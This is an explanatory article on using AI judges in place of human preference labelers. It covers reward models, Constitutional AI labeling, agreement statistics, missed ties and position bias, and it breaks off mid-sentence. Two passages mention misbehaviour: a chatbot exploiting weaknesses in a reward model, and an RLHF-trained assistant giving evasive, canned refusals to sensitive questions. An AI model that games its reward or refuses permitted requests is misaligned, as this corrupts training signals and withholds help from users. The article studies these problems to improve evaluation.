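# Replacing Human Preference Labelers with AI Judges: Which Failures Stayed, Went Away or Grew

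## From human labelers to AI judges working from written rules

Preference labeling is a step in training chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rater compares two answers that a language model has written to the same question and records which is better, or that they tie. The developer collects many of these records, called preference labels, and uses them to train the model toward the kind of answer raters prefer. The first raters were human labelers, whom developers pay to compare or rate answers, usually under written instructions. Since 2022, developers have moved much of this work to AI judges, which are language models that receive written rules and a pair of answers in a prompt and compare the answers.

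Human labelers may favor an answer because it is longer or sounds confident, and they often disagree with each other. An AI judge could share a given failing, be free of it, or have it worse, and it could also have failings that no labeler had. Anyone who replaces labelers with AI judges therefore has to check each failing separately.

### From one rule to a trained model

In an invented example, a developer writes the rule "choose the less harmful answer that still answers the question". A user asks whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) together, and the model writes two answers. The first says in two sentences that most healthy adults can take both, because the drugs work in different ways, and that the dose on each packet still applies. The second is five paragraphs long. It warns about liver damage, stomach bleeding, kidney disease and alcohol,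 urges the user twice to see a doctor, and mentions only in the fourth paragraph that most adults can combine the two. Neither answer contains anything false.

A rater reads the rule, the question and both answers, then picks one of the answers. Each choice produces one preference label, which records the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

One label does almost nothing, so the developer repeats the exercise over thousands of questions and trains a second model on the results. This is the reward model. It takes a question and one answer and puts out a number, and training adjusts the numbers until they fit the verdicts as well as they can. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the scores to the chance that one answer beats the other:

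P(short beats long) = σ(r_short − r_long), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. If the short answer scores 1.2 and the long one 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives the short answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

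In this standard setup, the reward model never receives the rule, only which answers won and which lost. If raters keep choosing the long, anxious answer in cases like the painkiller one, the reward model learns to give such answers high scores. The labels are the same whether raters think the rule requires that answer or are just impressed by its length.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Otherwise, as Liu and colleagues explain, the chatbot may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. The penalty limits the damage from a skewed reward model but doesn't correct the skew.

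This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the verdicts and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge does. Everything after the verdict can stay the same, which is a large part of why switching to AI judges was so easy.

### The human version

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, the researchers compared the candidates' rankings and their flags on sensitive text with the researchers' own judgments, scored their sample answers to delicate prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to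 judge. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the sample answers.

Once hired, labelers saw a prompt with four to nine model answers. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or followed the instruction. They then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties encouraged when two seemed about equal. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

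The written rules were long and fairly specific. In the version for the final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. Helpful answers used clear language and didn't ramble, for instance, and truthful ones rejected a false premise instead of hedging. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outranked helpfulness, but a much more helpful answer could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

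Those were the rules for *evaluating* the finished model. While collecting the labels that trained it, Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to put helpfulness first. Under those training instructions, the short answer to the painkiller question wins fairly easily. Under the evaluation instructions, a labeler who thinks the missing warnings make the short answer even slightly less safe should probably choose the long one, because this is medical advice and the exception doesn't apply. The same labeler could therefore choose different answers while following the instructions both times.

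A labeler's verdict already reflected the rule, the labeler's reading of it, and the labeler's own taste. Training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

### The step that Constitutional AI changed

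Later in 2022, a team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, replaced part of this labor with a language model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness (135,296 comparisons) but used a model to produce all the labels for harmlessness (182,831 comparisons).

The name comes from the "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English. The method has an earlier phase as well, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, but the labeling step is the one that replaced people. It goes like this:

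1. The developer takes a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer and has the chatbot write two responses.
2. A program draws one principle at random from a list of 16.
3. The judge (the paper's term is "feedback model") receives the conversation, the principle, and the two responses as options A and B. The prompt ends with the words "The answer is:". A few worked examples of the same task come before it.
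4. The program reads off the probability that the judge gives to each option, and scales the two so that they add up to 1.
5. Those probabilities become the label.

The method differs most from asking a person at step 5. Suppose the judge gives the short painkiller answer a probability of 0.42 and the long one 0.18, with the rest spread over other possible words. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.70 and 0.30. The label then records a 70% preference for the short answer, whereas a human labeler would normally just record that it won. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits that label best when the short answer scores about 0.85 higher than the long one. If the judge gave the two answers similar probabilities, the label would be near 50% and would hardly separate their scores.

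These graded labels worked much better than forcing each verdict to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning options it rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time.

They also tried having the judge reason in writing before it answered. This made the judge more accurate but its probabilities less useful, since a judge that has just written out which option it prefers will assign nearly all the probability to that option. They therefore clamped every label to between 40% and 60%, so that a judgment of 99% counted the same as one of 61%. Without the clamp, training was less steady and the trained chatbot drifted toward more extreme responses. But clamping also discarded most of the information about confidence that the graded labels had carried.

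Each label also depends on which of the 16 principles is drawn at random. One calls for the response that is less harmful, "more age-appropriate, and more family-friendly". Another calls for the less harmful response but warns against ones that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The long painkiller answer might well win under the first and lose under the second. Because the labels come from different principles, the reward model learns something like the average over them. Bai and colleagues found that this mixture gave more robust results than a single principle did, though words like "preachy" leave plenty of room for interpretation.

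Before training anything on AI labels, the team settled the better answer in 438 comparisons and tested whether models could pick it. When they wrote out their reasoning, the largest models came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that bigger ones would catch up. This is decent evidence that an AI judge could pick the better answer about as often as a reward model trained on human labels. It doesn't show whether the two made the same mistakes, which is what someone replacing labelers would most like to know.

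Developers had motives besides cost. Anyone can read 16 sentences describing what a developer wants, but it is very hard to work that out from tens of thousands of labels. And when the goal changes, the developer can edit a sentence and run the judge again instead of hiring people for another round of labeling.

### How developers use judges now

Giving the judge written rules, the basic method of 2022, is now ordinary practice, but the judge does more jobs. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method in which a reward model with access to the company's safety policies first filters the examples for fine-tuning and then supplies reward during reinforcement learning. Older reward models had only the labels, while this one has the policies available as it scores. If it misreads a policy, the error can directly affect the reward.

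OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a classification with their reasoning. The models classify content rather than rank pairs of answers, but the same contrast between labeled examples and written rules applies. Older safety classifiers never received the policy and had to infer it from thousands of labeled examples. Because the new models read the policy each time, a developer can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

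Anthropic's constitution has grown from a list into a long document that explains its reasons. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude uses this document to make several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Human labelers used to do this ranking, and the rankings Claude produces are used to train models in its own family.

AI judges have only partly replaced human labelers. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its methods. Its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still describes paid workers who help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A current model may well show the influence of both human and AI raters.

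Developers have also started to test whether models interpret the rules as their writers intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) came with a set of scenarios for this. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes guidance for gray areas and pairs of example answers, one that complies and one that doesn't. In ARGO, a method described on OpenAI's alignment blog, a model writes the rules itself, in the form of grading rubrics. A judge applies each rubric, and the rubric scores well if the judge's preferences then match those of an existing reward model. The rubrics therefore come to favor whatever that reward model scores highly, whether or not its scores are sound.

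### Inherited, removed, amplified, introduced

Comparing the bias of AI judges with that of people requires a standard to measure both against. For example, a panel of doctors and pharmacists might work slowly through 100 questions like the painkiller one, each with a short answer and a long one, and decide under the same rule that the long answer should win in 30. The painkiller question itself would be among the other 70. The neutral standard would then be 30 wins for long answers, and a rater who chose the long answer in exactly those 30 pairs would have no length bias.

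Now give the same 100 pairs to labelers and to a judge. The invented figures below show four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Standard | Labelers choose long | Judge chooses long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited: the judge shares the failure | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Removed: the judge no longer shows it | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Amplified: the judge shows it more strongly | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Introduced: the judge shows it and labelers did not | 30 | 30 | 45 |

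Real results will be less clear-cut. A judge that chose the long answer 37 times would have reduced the failure without removing it. One that chose it 15 times would have replaced the labelers' preference for long answers with a preference for short ones.

Without the standard, the second row of that table would show only that labelers chose long answers 45 times and the judge 30 times. A judge biased against long answers would produce the same numbers. For some failings, the standard doesn't have to come from experts. For example, a neutral rater who sees the same two answers in both orders picks the same answer each time.

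Both groups also need to judge the same pairs by the same rule, and the second condition is easy to miss. In Bai and colleagues' work, the assistant trained on human labels was often evasive and gave canned refusals to sensitive questions, while the one trained on AI harmlessness labels almost never did. But the older human labels came from workers who were told to choose the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues name that instruction as a likely source of the evasiveness. The AI judge was given different wording. When the team later told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an equally harmless but evasive one, their ratings changed too. The different instructions therefore probably explain some of the apparent difference between people and models.

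In the table, "inherited" describes a pattern, although the word suggests a cause. If labelers and judge both choose the long painkiller answer too often, the judge may have learned the habit from people's labels. The rule might equally have led both to that choice, since "less harmful" invites anybody to reward a warning. Or the judge may have learned it from ordinary text before any labeler was involved. Finding the cause takes evidence beyond the table.

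Human biases could plausibly reach some AI judges through training. OpenAI built its internal Safety Reasoner, the forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding a model for matching the correct judgments of human experts, so the model may have picked up the experts' blind spots as well as their skill. The reasoning judge in *Constitutional AI* had already been through RLHF on human helpfulness labels, but the paper's simpler judge was a pretrained model with no preference training. If a judge of that simpler kind favors long answers, preference labels didn't cause it, although human writing in general still might have.

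A developer can find the source of the leaning by changing one thing at a time, either testing the same judge before and after it trains on human labels or keeping the judge and rewording the rule. If rewording the painkiller rule makes the leaning disappear, the fix is a one-sentence edit. If the leaning appears only after training on human labels, editing the rule may do very little, and the developer should examine the labels.

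## Measuring how far judges agree with people

The simplest check on an AI judge is to give it pairs of answers that people have already compared and count how often it picks the same one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran an early version of this check at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first circulated in 2023). Their judge was PaLM 2, a Google language model. The pairs came from existing collections of human preference labels for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, being helpful in conversation, and being harmless in conversation. The judge gave each answer in a pair a probability, and the researchers counted a match when the human rater had chosen the more probable answer.

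Giving the judge detailed instructions barely changed how often it agreed with people. The short prompt more or less asked which answer was better, while the detailed one was modeled on the instructions that human raters get. On summaries, the judge matched people 76.1% of the time with the short prompt and 77.4% with the detailed one. Asking it to reason before answering raised the detailed prompt's figure to 78.0%, the best result. On helpful replies, agreement was 67.8% without the detailed instructions and 67.6% with them, and on harmless replies they added 0.7 points. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, each of these figures could be off by about 1.4 points through sampling alone. The sampling error in the difference between the prompts is probably smaller, because both ran on the same pairs.

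Summaries may be a poor test of written rules, because a language model already has a fair idea of what makes a summary good. Written rules can matter much more when they define a scale, because no rater can guess where a grade like "critical" is supposed to start. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of how models check AI-written clinical notes, one model family graded 64% of 472 test items as critical with a written rubric and 51% without one.

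### Setting up a fair comparison

Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with an earlier estimate by the OpenAI researchers who built the summary dataset, who found that raters agreed with each other about 73% to 77% of the time. The judge therefore seemed to agree with people at least as often as people agreed with each other.

That comparison favors the judge. For summaries, Lee and colleagues had kept only the pairs where the human rater reported high confidence, while the 73–77% estimate was for the whole dataset. Those pairs were presumably easier, so people would probably have agreed on them more often too. The judge also had to pick a winner every time, so the test couldn't measure whether it recognized ties.

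A better comparison is simple, but it takes more human labor than may seem worthwhile for a task that is about to be automated. It uses a random sample of the cases the judge will actually label, including hard ones. The people and the judge get identical written rules, including what counts as a tie. At least three people label every case, without conferring. If they discuss the difficult cases, they will settle on a shared interpretation that isn't in the rules given to the judge.

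The evaluator then measures, on the same cases, how often two people agree and how often the judge agrees with a person. The evaluator compares the judge's rate with the human rate rather than with 100%. For example, InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a judge that agreed with them 73% of the time would do about as well as another labeler.

An evaluator who scores a judge against a panel's majority needs to score each panel member the same way, leaving out that member's own vote. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this well. Three physicians who had not helped write the rubrics made the same 1,296 judgments as an automated grader, each on whether an answer met one criterion. The researchers compared the grader with the majority of the three physicians. They compared each physician with the other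 two, and a fourth physician decided the cases where those two disagreed. Each rater was therefore compared with what was in effect a majority of three physicians, not counting the rater's own vote. The grader agreed with that majority 94.5% of the time, and the physicians averaged 92.3%. All the answers came from a single model, so the result may not apply to other models' answers.

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, simply by making fewer errors than a single labeler. Suppose each pair has a verdict that most careful labelers would reach, and that any one labeler reaches it 85% of the time, with errors independent of the others'. Two labelers then agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. A judge that reaches the consensus verdict 90% of the time agrees with a given labeler in 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of cases. Even a judge that always reached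 the consensus verdict would agree with a given labeler only 85% of the time, because the labeler would be wrong in the other 15% of cases.

In practice, labelers' errors aren't independent. If most labelers favor long answers, the consensus will too, and a judge with the same bias will agree with it more often. A judge can therefore have a high agreement rate and still have inherited the labelers' bias.

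### Correcting for chance

Two raters who flip coins will agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa takes that into account:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement rate, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters chose each label as often as they do now, but at random. Suppose a judge and a labeler agree on 85% of pairs, and each chooses the first answer half the time. By chance, they would both choose the first answer in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both choose the second in another 25%, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

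The same 85% agreement can give a much lower kappa. Suppose two raters mark answers as acceptable or not, and each accepts 90% of them. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17. The raters agree only slightly more often than they would if each had accepted 90% of the answers at random, without reading them.

Published figures usually match this calculation. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, has a model grader and human raters decide whether a piece of work meets each criterion on a list. They agree 96.2% of the time. Each passes about 70% of criteria, so they would agree 57.6% of the time by chance. The formula then gives 0.91, which equals the published kappa to two decimals.

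*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the most extensive recent study, reports figures that are harder to reconcile. It tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments on three sets of questions. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, judged by human experts. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs with a known preferred answer. Every judge worked from the same prompt template. The researchers turned off or limited built-in reasoning where a model had it, so the results may understate what some models can do.

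On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human verdict 78.8% to 85.1% of the time, but their kappas ranged from only 0.376 to 0.511. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, with 84.9% agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to matches that occur by chance, which raw agreement includes and kappa corrects for.

Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. For that, chance agreement (p_e) would have to be about 0.69. Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench's labels as evenly spread over first answer, second answer and tie, and they put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.77.

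The likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. Norman and colleagues compute raw agreement only where the human picked a winner, a common practice for MT-Bench. Their kappa seems to cover every pair, with "tie" as a third label. An invented set of 300 pairs shows how much this could matter. People prefer the first answer in 100 pairs, prefer the second in 100, and call the remaining 100 ties. The judge picks the same winner as people in 170 of the 200 decided pairs (85%) but recognizes only 32 of the 100 ties. Over all 300 pairs, it agrees with people 202 times (67.3%), which gives a kappa of 0.51 with a chance level of one third.

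That is very close to the published pair. In this reconstruction, about 18 points of the gap come from ties and 16 from the correction for chance agreement. Results on RewardBench, whose reference labels contain no ties, support this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with 95.6% of its labels, which should give a kappa of about 0.91 if the preferred response appears equally often in each position. The published kappa is 0.898.

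Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa beside any raw agreement figure, which is sound advice if both numbers come from the same pairs. But a developer who reads that "85% agreement" really means a kappa near 0.5 may conclude that the judge is bad at picking winners, when the problem may well be that it picks winners in pairs that people consider ties.

The choice of test also changes which judge looks best. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 has a kappa of 0.489 with MT-Bench's human preferences and 0.875 with JudgeBench's correct answers. It is evidently good at identifying correct answers, so its moderate kappa on preferences could reflect noisy human labels as much as a weak judge. A kappa between human labelers on the same pairs would help to separate these explanations, but the study's agreement tables do not include one.

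### Judges that won't call a tie

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied ties directly in *PRIMEAPE*. They collected 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, annotators chose the better answer or declared a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The 15 annotators, all native or near-native speakers of the languages they worked in, gave 11,025 verdicts in total. Twelve AI judges then judged the same pairs on the same criteria.

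The people called a great many ties, and how many depended on the criterion.

| Criterion | Share of human verdicts that were ties |
|---|---|
| Safety | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% |
| Relevance | 42.7% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% |

Two answers to a gardening question are usually both harmless, and often both true, but most readers will still prefer one.

Mikhailov and colleagues compared the twelve judges with a rule that ignores the answers and always gives the label people used most for that criterion and language. The rule is right 66.0% of the time. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 68.8%, though GPT-5 came close at 65.6%. The judges called far fewer ties than people did, which sharply lowered their agreement with people on safety. Three judges matched people on just 6% of the Yoruba safety verdicts because they almost always named a winner.

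The baseline has an unfair advantage because it is given in advance how often people used each label, but it is useless as a judge. Nine of the twelve judges beat it on macro-F1, a score that gives "first", "second" and "tie" equal weight however rare each is. The best judge scored 49.4, against 28.3 for the baseline. So most of the judges could tell better answers from worse ones to some degree, but they did not recognize when the difference was too small to matter.

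Some of the mismatch may come from the annotators. They called naturalness a tie in 2.5% of Hindi pairs and 95.1% of French ones. The answers in the two languages differ, but probably not enough to explain that gap, so the French and Hindi annotators probably had different ideas of how big a difference must be to count. Only one person labeled each pair before a reviewer checked it, so the study couldn't measure how often two people would have agreed. Without that figure, a low score doesn't show that a judge is worse than a second annotator would have been. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle ties better.

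Missed ties harm training because the reward model learns from whatever made the judge pick one of two equally good answers. An evaluator should therefore keep ties in the test and report how often the judge picks the same winner when people picked one, how many of the human ties it recognizes, and how its overall tie rate compares with the human rate. If ties are thrown out, only the first of these can be measured.

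If the judge outputs probabilities, as in *Constitutional AI*, a developer could also try simply counting any verdict between, say, 45% and 55% as a tie. The developer should set the width of that band using a sample that people have labeled, so that the judge's verdicts include about as many ties as theirs, and then test it on fresh pairs. This works only if the judge's probabilities are close to even when people see no difference.

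### Experts and model graders with the same rubric

In many recent studies, experts and a model grader score each answer against the same rubric, which is more specific than stating a preference. Developers do something similar when they give a judge written rules. Most of these studies also measure how far the experts agree with each other.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects work products from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and slide decks. Professionals compared these blind, taking over an hour per comparison on average, and OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate their judgments. The grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper alternative to experts but does not consider it a full substitute.

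Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested eight language models on five clinical tasks that physicians had already scored with published rubrics. On three tasks, the best proprietary model agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with each other, or slightly better. It fell short on the other two, and which model was best varied by task. On one set of diagnostic cases scored with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as the physicians 68% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 28% to 30% of the time. A hospital that chose its judge by general reputation could easily have picked GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

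In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people and a model grader awarded partial credit for business tasks. The model's scores fell within ten percentage points of people's 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for scores from two people.

| Study | What the raters scored | Measure | People with people | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work products, compared in pairs | Agreement rate | 71% | 66% |
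| *MKA* | Criteria for professional tasks, pass or fail | Agreement rate | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Buckley and colleagues, best judge | Emergency department cases | Agreement rate | 88% | 91% |
| Buckley and colleagues, best judge | Decisions on managing a patient | Agreement rate | 95% | 84% |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Criteria for clinical reasoning | Kappa | 0.810 | 0.861 |
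| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Partial credit on business tasks | Scores within 10 points | 46.7% | 40% |

The rows use different measures, so the last two columns can be compared only within a row. In most rows, the judge's agreement with people is within a few points of people's agreement with each other, and sometimes higher. But a small gap can still matter. In *MKA*, two people gave different verdicts about 0.2% of the time, and the grader differed from people 3.8% of the time, roughly 19 times as often. The same result looks almost perfect when the grader's agreement rate is expressed as a share of the human rate, at 96.4%. When a rubric is so clear that people almost never disagree, ambiguity can't explain the judge's errors.

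When people disagree a lot, a judge can agree with them as well as they agree with each other and still not be very reliable. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had experts rate conversations for skill in resolving conflict and managing projects. Even after several rounds of calibration, the experts reached kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64 with each other, and the model's agreement with them was about the same. This is a decent reason to use the model in place of a second expert, but a weaker reason to trust any single rating, whether from the model or an expert.

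HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, uses criteria written by physicians. Its original grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts on whether answers met those criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme, and argues that their disagreement limits how high any grader could score. But how graders compare with physicians also depends on which graders and cases are used. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the test for Japan, also checked its graders in English on 52 of the original cases. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other.

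An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge scores higher or lower than people do. In the business study, the grader gave scores 6.4 points higher on average than people did. Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored the cases with the 19-point rubric 15 points lower than physicians did. A constant offset may be harmless when the judge only ranks answers, because it cancels out, but it matters a great deal when the developer uses a fixed pass mark.

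Buckley and colleagues also tried to improve agreement with the physicians. Putting a few physician-scored examples in the prompt raised agreement on some tasks and lowered it on others, on one task from 76% to 67%. Fine-tuning a small open model on between 2 and 46 scored cases per task raised its agreement on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 points. On the emergency department cases, however, its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 while its raw agreement rose, so raw agreement alone would have hidden the decline.

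### When people are not a gold standard

These measures treat human verdicts as the standard, even though people make mistakes, misread rules and disagree with each other for good reasons. A judge that disagrees with them may therefore be right.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide the most direct test. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies in which researchers had sorted texts into two classes, for example by whether a passage concerned gun control or whether it used emotive rhetoric. Thirteen language models and the three authors, all doctoral students in political science, then classified the texts separately using the same written codebooks. The authors didn't discuss hard cases or look anything up.

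Agreement varied greatly by concept. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters, was 0.869 for negative campaigning and −0.022, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric. One study of commercial issues had 90% raw agreement but an alpha of only 0.372, because few of its texts were positive and two coders could agree most of the time by answering no.

Every model but the oldest agreed with people more in the studies where people agreed more with each other. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and these models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, people's alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

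Nakamura and colleagues then checked whether models and human coders had difficulty with the same texts. They compared the models' labels with one coder's, both on texts where the other two coders agreed and on texts where they disagreed. In the more reliable studies, the models matched that coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. Much of the apparent model error therefore occurs on texts that people also disagree about. The researchers conclude that label quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive people over recent models.

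This is fairly strong evidence for sorting texts into two classes, but it has some limits. The three coders had no training or practice on these codebooks, so a trained team would probably have agreed more, giving the models a higher level of agreement to match. The codebooks were also written with help from GPT-5.5, which might have suited the models, although the main findings held in a separate check on three studies with their original, more detailed codebooks. Shared difficulty also doesn't prove correctness, because people and models could misread the same sentence of a codebook in the same way.

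Measured agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 crowd workers a selection of the same texts, and those workers agreed with the three coders much less than the models did. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, found something similar when they classified the kinds of evaluation expressed in TED talks. Their 24 students didn't reach high agreement, even after a semester of training, and the models did best when measured against an experienced linguist. A judge that replaces crowd workers might therefore disagree with them often and still be closer to what an expert would say. For this reason, it's worth having an expert panel label part of the sample, even if experts never did the original job.

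A different problem arises when the rule allows more than one verdict. Most tests still make the rater pick one, then treat the majority's pick as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, names the condition "rating indeterminacy".

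An invented example shows how this happens. The rule clearly settles 60 of 100 pairs like the painkiller one, and a careful reader could defend either verdict on the other 40. The labelers have to choose, so on those 40 they mostly pick the short answer out of habit. Judge X gets 57 of the 60 clear pairs right but matches the labelers on only 12 of the open ones. Judge Y gets only 48 of the clear pairs right but matches the labelers on 30 of the open ones because it shares their habit.

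| | Clear pairs correct (of 60) | Open pairs matched (of 40) | Agreement with labelers | Defensible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 57 | 12 | 69% | 97% |
| Judge Y | 48 | 30 | 78% | 88% |

The usual test prefers Y, which makes four times as many real errors.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable instead of just one. A labeler who marks both "short wins" and "long wins" for the two painkiller answers thinks the rule can be read either way, while one who calls a tie thinks the answers are equally good. In the March 2025 version of their paper, they had five commercial models rate online comments for toxicity. The standard method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by their method, which allows for several reasonable ratings.

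That figure comes from one dataset and one kind of judgment, so the loss elsewhere could be much smaller. The method also needs raters who take the question seriously, since someone who marks every option as reasonable makes any judge look right. An evaluator can reduce the rating work by using the method only on cases where the panel split, since a single correct label is most doubtful there.

The objection therefore shows that one person's label, or even the majority's, can't be treated as the truth, but human labels are still needed. The labelers' verdicts, mistakes included, are the right comparison for testing whether the judge will behave like the people it replaces. Testing whether it applies the rule correctly requires a neutral standard instead.

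*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a set of documentation guidelines for AI judges, points out that matching a reference covers only one aspect of a judge's validity. It asks developers to record how they built the test set, whether it includes hard cases, and what the results look like before averaging. The unaveraged results are easy to skip but probably the most useful. A judge that disagrees with people on 15% of pairs has an agreement rate of 85% whether it disagrees at random or chooses the longer answer in every one of those pairs.

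## When the order of the answers decides the verdict

Position bias means favoring an answer because of its place in the prompt. It's easier to check for than most biases because the test needs no human labels.

Some early judges were very sensitive to the order of the answers. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot. They could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions just by changing the order.

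### Counting the verdicts that change

The evaluator gives the judge every pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If the same answer wins both times, order made no difference, but if the judge picks the first answer both times, or the second both times, order decided the verdict. A judge that is allowed to call ties can also pick a winner in one order and call a tie in the other.

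Many studies boil this down to an average, such as the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot. An unbiased judge would score 50%, since each answer appears once in each slot. But a judge whose verdicts often depend on order can score 50% too. Here are two invented judges that each see 100 pairs in both orders and always have to pick a winner:

| | Same answer wins twice | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | First slot's share of all 200 verdicts |
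|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge M | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Judge N | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60% |

Order decides 20 pairs for each of them. Judge M's average looks perfect only because its two leanings cancel out.

In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues found that the judge Qwen3-32B had almost no position bias on average, favoring the second answer by about one percentage point. Yet swapping the answers changed 31.9% of its verdicts. It picked whichever answer came first in both orders in 4.9% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 5.7%. In the remaining 21% or so, it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other.

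A judge may give different verdicts on exactly the same prompt, so order doesn't cause every change that follows a swap. The evaluator should therefore repeat some pairs without swapping them and compare how often the verdict changes with and without the swap. When Norman and colleagues tested the judge Minimax M2.7 on MT-Bench, swapping the answers changed 18.1% of its verdicts. Its repeated runs already disagreed with each other about 11% of the time, so order probably explains less than half of the changes.

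### Results from older and newer judges

Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers for three sizes of PaLM 2 on the summary task. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, a smaller one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those cases the largest model nearly always chose the first position, and the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second.

Recent judges vary enormously. These are some of the results from Norman and colleagues:

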